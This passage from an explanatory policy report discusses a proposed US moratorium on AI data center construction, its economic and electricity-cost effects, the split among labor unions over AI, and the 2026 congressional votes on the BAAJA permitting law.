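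The ban would have the least effect on China, the competitor that opponents of a halt worry about most, because China makes its own AI chips. Sanders has rejected the idea that the United States must race China, and he points out that AI executives have said they would welcome a slowdown. But in the statements his office cites, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said they would support one if other countries slowed down too. The Moratorium Act would take effect whatever China did, and it does not direct the president to seek an agreement.

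Supporters could reply that the United States cannot credibly ask China to stop while building data centers as fast as it can, and that an American halt would give China less reason to hurry. Both are possible, but China could also use the time to catch up, and the act has no provision for that.

### Would a halt cause a recession?

Abruptly halting data center construction could seriously damage the economy. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US economic growth in the first half of 2025. Construction workers would be among the first to lose work, which is one reason their unions oppose a moratorium.

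But the 92% figure overstates what the country would lose. Companies import much of this equipment, so imports would fall along with investment. Furman also noted that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, which would have helped other industries. These effects would take time, but companies would cancel orders at once. A recession is therefore a real risk, though not certain.

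Sanders's broadest answer to complaints of overreaction, given in his "national emergency" speech, is that it is better to be safe than sorry. By that reasoning, giving up growth is a form of insurance. That may be worthwhile if AI could kill everyone and a halt would make that much less likely, but it is a lot of growth to give up for lower electricity bills.

### Could data centers pay their own way?

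Data centers can raise other people's electricity bills because utilities usually spread the cost of new power plants and lines across all their customers. If a utility builds for a data center that never opens, or that uses less power than planned, households can end up paying for the unused equipment.

Regulators can shift much of this risk back. Rules that Ohio approved in 2025 for the utility AEP Ohio require large new data centers to pay for at least 85% of the electricity they say they need, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. States can also require a deposit or a fee for leaving early.

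Such charges deal with the local network better than with the wider power market. When demand grows faster than supply, the price of electricity rises for everyone in the region, including people whose utility has strict rules. In the mid-Atlantic market run by the grid operator PJM, an independent monitor attributed billions of dollars of extra costs to data centers. To prevent this, regulators could require data centers to bring new power supplies or to cut their use when the grid is short of power.

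Some residents would refuse a data center no matter how much money they were offered, and residents also object to noise, water use and gas turbines. But states can limit all three, and local governments can reject projects. Congress could also pass the act's local conditions, such as the ban on subsidies and the community veto, without stopping construction elsewhere.

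## Where do the unions stand, and have Democratic leaders moved?

The AFL-CIO wants employers to negotiate with workers over AI, but it does not support halting data center construction, and its construction unions campaign against such halts. Many leading Democrats now call for stricter rules on AI, though few have gone as far as Sanders. The main test in 2026 was a vote on a permitting law. Chuck Schumer sided with the construction unions, but most Democrats in Congress voted no.

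### What the AFL-CIO asks for

Nine days after Sanders released the staff report, the federation published *Artificial Intelligence: Principles to Protect Workers* (2025), which sets out eight principles, most of them about the workplace. Employers would have to negotiate before adopting new technology, tell workers what data they collect and get their consent. A person would have to review automated decisions, and workers could appeal decisions about their schedules, pay, discipline, hiring or firing. Workers who lost their jobs to AI would get advance notice, income support and retraining. The federation also wants AI companies to pay writers and performers for the work they train their models on.

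Sanders is mainly concerned with who owns the gains from AI, while the AFL-CIO wants a say in how employers use it. The AFL-CIO's principles contain no forecast of job losses, so the case for them is much the same whether AI replaces 97 million workers or mostly gives managers better ways to monitor employees.

In the AFL-CIO's *Resolution 7* (2026), delegates to the federation's convention in Minneapolis repeated the eight principles in angrier language. They accused "Big Tech billionaires" of pushing technologies that are often "fundamentally flawed" and told politicians to choose between Big Tech and working people. But they also asked for faster permits for energy projects and for data centers built and run by union labor, and did not ask for a moratorium. They said data center companies should pay their fair share of taxes, energy and water costs, and lose any subsidies if they break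 labor standards.

The resolution passed easily, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). Each side got something, which probably helped. Nurses and office workers got a promise to fight harmful AI at work, and electricians got an endorsement of data centers.

The federation's Tech Institute has since worked with the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank close to the unions, on a series of proposals for federal law. The first brief covers unemployment insurance and the wider safety net for people who have already lost their jobs. American unemployment benefits usually last no more than 26 weeks, which is not long for someone whose occupation is shrinking. The second brief, *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, came out on November 30, 2026. In it, EPI argues that workers know best how AI affects their jobs, and that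 unions have already negotiated limits on surveillance and protections against displacement.

### What bargaining would require of an employer

Under the AFL-CIO's principles, an insurance company that wanted AI to handle routine claims would have to explain the system to the union and negotiate over its consequences before installing it. A contract might guarantee that nobody loses a job because of the system, or that a person reviews every claim it rejects. It might also bar managers from using the system's records to discipline staff.

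Federal law requires employers to bargain with a union over pay, hours and working conditions. Employers must generally bargain over how new technology affects workers, including severance pay, but they often argue that the decision to adopt it is theirs alone. The AFL-CIO wants them to bargain over "development and deployment" as well. Unions still would not have a veto, because an employer can usually impose its last offer if talks reach a genuine deadlock. The union's main recourse is then to strike.

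Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* describes an employer that already works in roughly this way. Management negotiates with a works council, an elected employee body common in Europe, over how a new system will affect employment, service quality and the work people do. One joint committee reviews how the company uses employee data, and another checks AI tools against agreed ethical rules. In 2024 the two sides agreed on shift-planning software that builds a roster around the shifts workers choose.

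This approach has a weakness in the United States, where only about 6% of private-sector workers belong to a union. EPI therefore wants Congress to pass the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act, which would make it easier to form unions and penalize employers who retaliate. It made the same demand in an earlier program, *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI*. The Senate has never passed the PRO Act.

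Bargaining also does little for young people whom employers have stopped hiring. A union could bargain for a minimum number of entry-level positions, but its members might reasonably care more about protecting their own jobs.

### Why the unions are divided

Most of the disagreement follows from the work each union's members do. For construction workers, data centers have made up for a slump elsewhere. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, reports that, excluding data centers, private nonresidential construction spending fell nearly 8% in the year to June 2026. Spending on data center construction reached a record $6.5 billion in July. In Northern Virginia, this construction has given members of Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) far more hours and allowed the local to take on hundreds of apprentices.

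The building trades also have formal ties to the industry. North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), a coalition of 14 construction unions, announced a training partnership with OpenAI in March 2026. In April it announced a labor agreement for a campus that OpenAI and Oracle are building in Michigan as part of their Stargate project. Unions including the electricians and plumbers later joined OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone in an alliance to fight moratoriums, as Bomey (2026) reported in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*.

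These unions are useful allies for technology companies. According to Fortune (2026), the unions answer complaints about noise, water and electricity bills more bluntly than executives do, and they force Democrats to choose between them and progressives. Electricians who need the work are also likely to be more persuasive at town meetings than company lawyers.

Other unions have less to gain from construction. The American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees (AFSCME), whose members' wages come from taxes, objects to the tax breaks that states offer developers. In the resolution *Data Centers* (2026), AFSCME opposed subsidies, called for local control and told its affiliates to consider supporting state and local moratoriums. It also asked for prevailing wages on data center construction, a demand it shares with the building trades.

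The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) has a position that is harder to classify. Its members do not build data centers, but the union partners with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers to use AI. Its president, Randi Weingarten, appeared at the event where Sanders unveiled his moratorium bill, then said over the summer that the AFT did not support a national halt. Fearing what AI will do to schools is consistent with wanting teachers to learn to use it, but the partnership also gives the union a stake in good relations with the companies.

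The Teamsters want to keep robotaxis and driverless trucks off the roads unless a human safety operator is on board, but they supported the permitting law. For a truck drivers' union, driverless vehicles are a more immediate threat than the data centers where AI models are trained.

The argument became public in late summer 2026. Don Slaiman, the political coordinator of IBEW Local 26, wrote in the New York Times in August that people who want to keep streaming movies, banking online and talking to chatbots should support data centers. Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union (OPEIU), replied in the Guardian in September that labor should unite against building them because of the technology they make possible.

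Slaiman's argument works better for data centers in general than for the AI boom, since streaming and online banking ran well before companies began building the enormous sites that people are now protesting. The problem with Turner's position is that if union electricians refused the work, developers would try to hire nonunion ones, and office workers would face the same software. A united labor movement could matter more in politics, because lawmakers could no longer cite union jobs as a reason to approve a project. But unity would mean asking construction workers to give up good jobs now to protect office jobs that might disappear later.

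### The fight over the permitting law

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) forced the unions and Democrats to take sides. Democratic senators Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island introduced it in September 2026 with Republicans Shelley Moore Capito and Mike Lee. The Senate later put its text into an unrelated tax bill, so *Roll Call 332* (Office of the Clerk, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) lists it as the "Survivor Justice Tax Prevention Act".

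The law shortens federal environmental reviews and the time opponents have to challenge approvals in court. It also makes permits harder for a presidential administration to cancel and expands federal authority over power lines between states. It applies to wind and solar farms as well as gas pipelines and power plants. Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, calls it "very much a data center bill" because a shortage of power is the biggest obstacle to opening data centers, even though little of the text is about them.

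The law's Democratic sponsors presented it partly as a way to control data centers. Heinrich said it would "make data centers pay their fair share of electricity and grid costs", and his office also promised lower bills, more than 100,000 jobs and lower carbon emissions. Edwards (2026), in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, explains that federal regulators must require large data centers to pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. States could use the money to lower other customers' rates.

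Heinrich's office, citing the consultancy Grid Strategies, estimated that data centers would contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years, about $35 billion more than under existing policy. The extra comes to $3.5 billion a year, or about $26 per American household if households received all of it. That would help, but few people would notice it on their bills. To hold down regional power prices, supporters are relying instead on the new power plants and lines that the law is supposed to speed up.

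Critics replied that the payments were part of a law that would produce more data centers. Allie Rosenbluth of Oil Change International, an environmental group, called it "a massive giveaway to the data center industry". The Sierra Club's director said it took power away from communities and Native American tribes. Senator Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin supports making data centers pay, but her office said the package strips states and communities of their say over what gets built. Jeff Merkley of Oregon made a similar point about costs and warned of more gas-powered data centers.

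The effect on local control is narrower than some of these statements suggest. Merkley objected that communities would have less time to challenge projects and that states would have less power over water quality. Neither change would by itself stop a town from refusing to rezone land for a data center, but residents would find it harder to use a federal lawsuit or a state water permit to block a pipeline or power plant.

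The AFL-CIO, NABTU, the Teamsters and most of the large construction unions backed the law, according to McIntosh (2026), in *Lame duck Congress passes permitting reform*. Opponents included the National Education Association (NEA), the largest teachers' union, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU) and the Association of Flight Attendants. The ILWU left the AFL-CIO in 2013 and the NEA has traditionally stayed outside it, so the federation faced less open dissent from its own members than this list might suggest. The federation had already asked for faster permits and fairer data center costs at its June convention.

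Sanders voted against both taking up the bill and passing it. The Senate agreed to take it up on November 9 by 73 to 25, with 23 Democrats opposed, as Greenwood (2026) reported in *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills*. By the final vote on November 19, 30 Democrats were opposed. The bill passed by 62 to 33, with Schumer and 13 other Democrats in favor, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2026). Some news reports counted 15 Democrats in favor because they included Angus King of Maine, an independent who caucuses with the party.

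Opponents of the bill protested at the Brooklyn office of Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, on November 30. The House passed it the next day by 249 to 176. Democrats voted against it by 165 to 46, according to *H.R. 2347, as amended* (2026) on Incumbent, a site that tracks congressional votes. James Clyburn of South Carolina, a former member of the House leadership, was among the 46. Only 202 Republicans voted yes, so the bill would have failed without Democratic support. President Trump signed it on December 3, the White House announced in *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026).

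The vote is an imperfect test of where Democrats stand on AI. Opponents who explained their votes mostly cited water, gas, tribal rights and Trump's control of the agencies that issue permits. Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada, for example, said the country needed permitting reform but objected to changes that tribes did not support. A senator could share all of Sanders's fears about jobs and still vote yes, since nothing in the public debate over the bill suggested that it would change how many workers AI replaces, except by affecting how many data centers get built.

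### What unions got from California's governor

State governments offer a more direct test, because legislatures have voted on the workplace rules that unions want. In 2025, California's union federation sponsored SB 7, which would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire people. It would also have required employers to tell workers when using automated systems to make decisions about them. Governor Gavin Newsom, a likely presidential candidate, vetoed the bill that October. He said he shared the concern about misuse but found the notice requirements unfocused and the restrictions too broad.

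Employers had a fair point about notices, since much ordinary scheduling software makes decisions of some kind. That objection is weaker against the firing rule, which would have required little more than that a manager look at the evidence.

Newsom issued an executive order on AI in 2026, but it did not satisfy the unions. Chrissy Lynch, who leads the AFL-CIO in Massachusetts, told Axios that the order "says the right things, but it's just more research". By late October, though, the AFL-CIO was applauding an AI law in California. Bomey reported that the federation was also pressing state legislatures to limit surveillance of workers and require human oversight of health care decisions.

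Congress could undo such gains by passing a national law that overrides state rules. In a 2026 statement published by the Economic Policy Institute, the AFL-CIO, the AFT and AFSCME asked for federal AI legislation that would be "a floor, not a ceiling", so that states could pass stronger rules. Unions can agree on this request even if they disagree about data centers.

### Have Democratic leaders moved?

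Public opinion gives Democratic leaders a reason to move. Mills Rodrigo cites a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area, and measures against data centers did well in the November 2026 elections. These results are weaker evidence of support for a national halt than of local opposition, because many people would object to a data center nearby but not to one in another state.

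Workers also favor limits on AI in the workplace by wide margins and trust unions more than either party to push for them, according to a poll that the AFL-CIO released in May (Ryan, 2026, *New Data Shows High Trust In Unions On AI, AFL-CIO Says*). The federation has an interest in showing that workers trust unions, but it would be surprising if many workers trusted politicians more.

Democrats have changed what they say about AI. Axios reported in June that many potential 2028 presidential candidates in the party were calling for more AI regulation, including governors who had earlier welcomed AI projects for the jobs and investment. The AFL-CIO did not invite any of them to its convention, and its president, Liz Shuler, complained of "a dearth of leadership" from elected officials on protecting workers.

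Senators often mentioned as possible candidates split on BAAJA. Cory Booker, Mark Kelly and Jon Ossoff voted against it, Ruben Gallego and Elissa Slotkin voted for it, and Chris Murphy did not vote. Kelly and Gallego both represent Arizona, so local interests alone cannot explain the split. Ocasio-Cortez, another possible candidate, is the House sponsor of the national moratorium, which puts her at odds with the building trades and the AFL-CIO's stated policy.

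So far the pressure has had more effect on what data centers must pay than on whether companies can build them. Even supporters of a law to speed construction felt they had to promise that the industry would cover its costs, and opponents such as Baldwin and Merkley agreed that it should. This change suits the AFL-CIO, which wants both the construction jobs and lower bills for its members. It does much less for workers who fear that AI will replace them. The unions have no comparable federal law on automated firing, advance notice of job cuts or bargaining over AI.

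Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, so they can more easily hold votes on these questions, though Trump could veto whatever they pass. They may also have to compete with Republicans for voters worried about AI. Josh Hawley of Missouri, whom Axios names among possible Republican candidates for president, has grown more critical of AI and was one of two Republican senators to vote against BAAJA.
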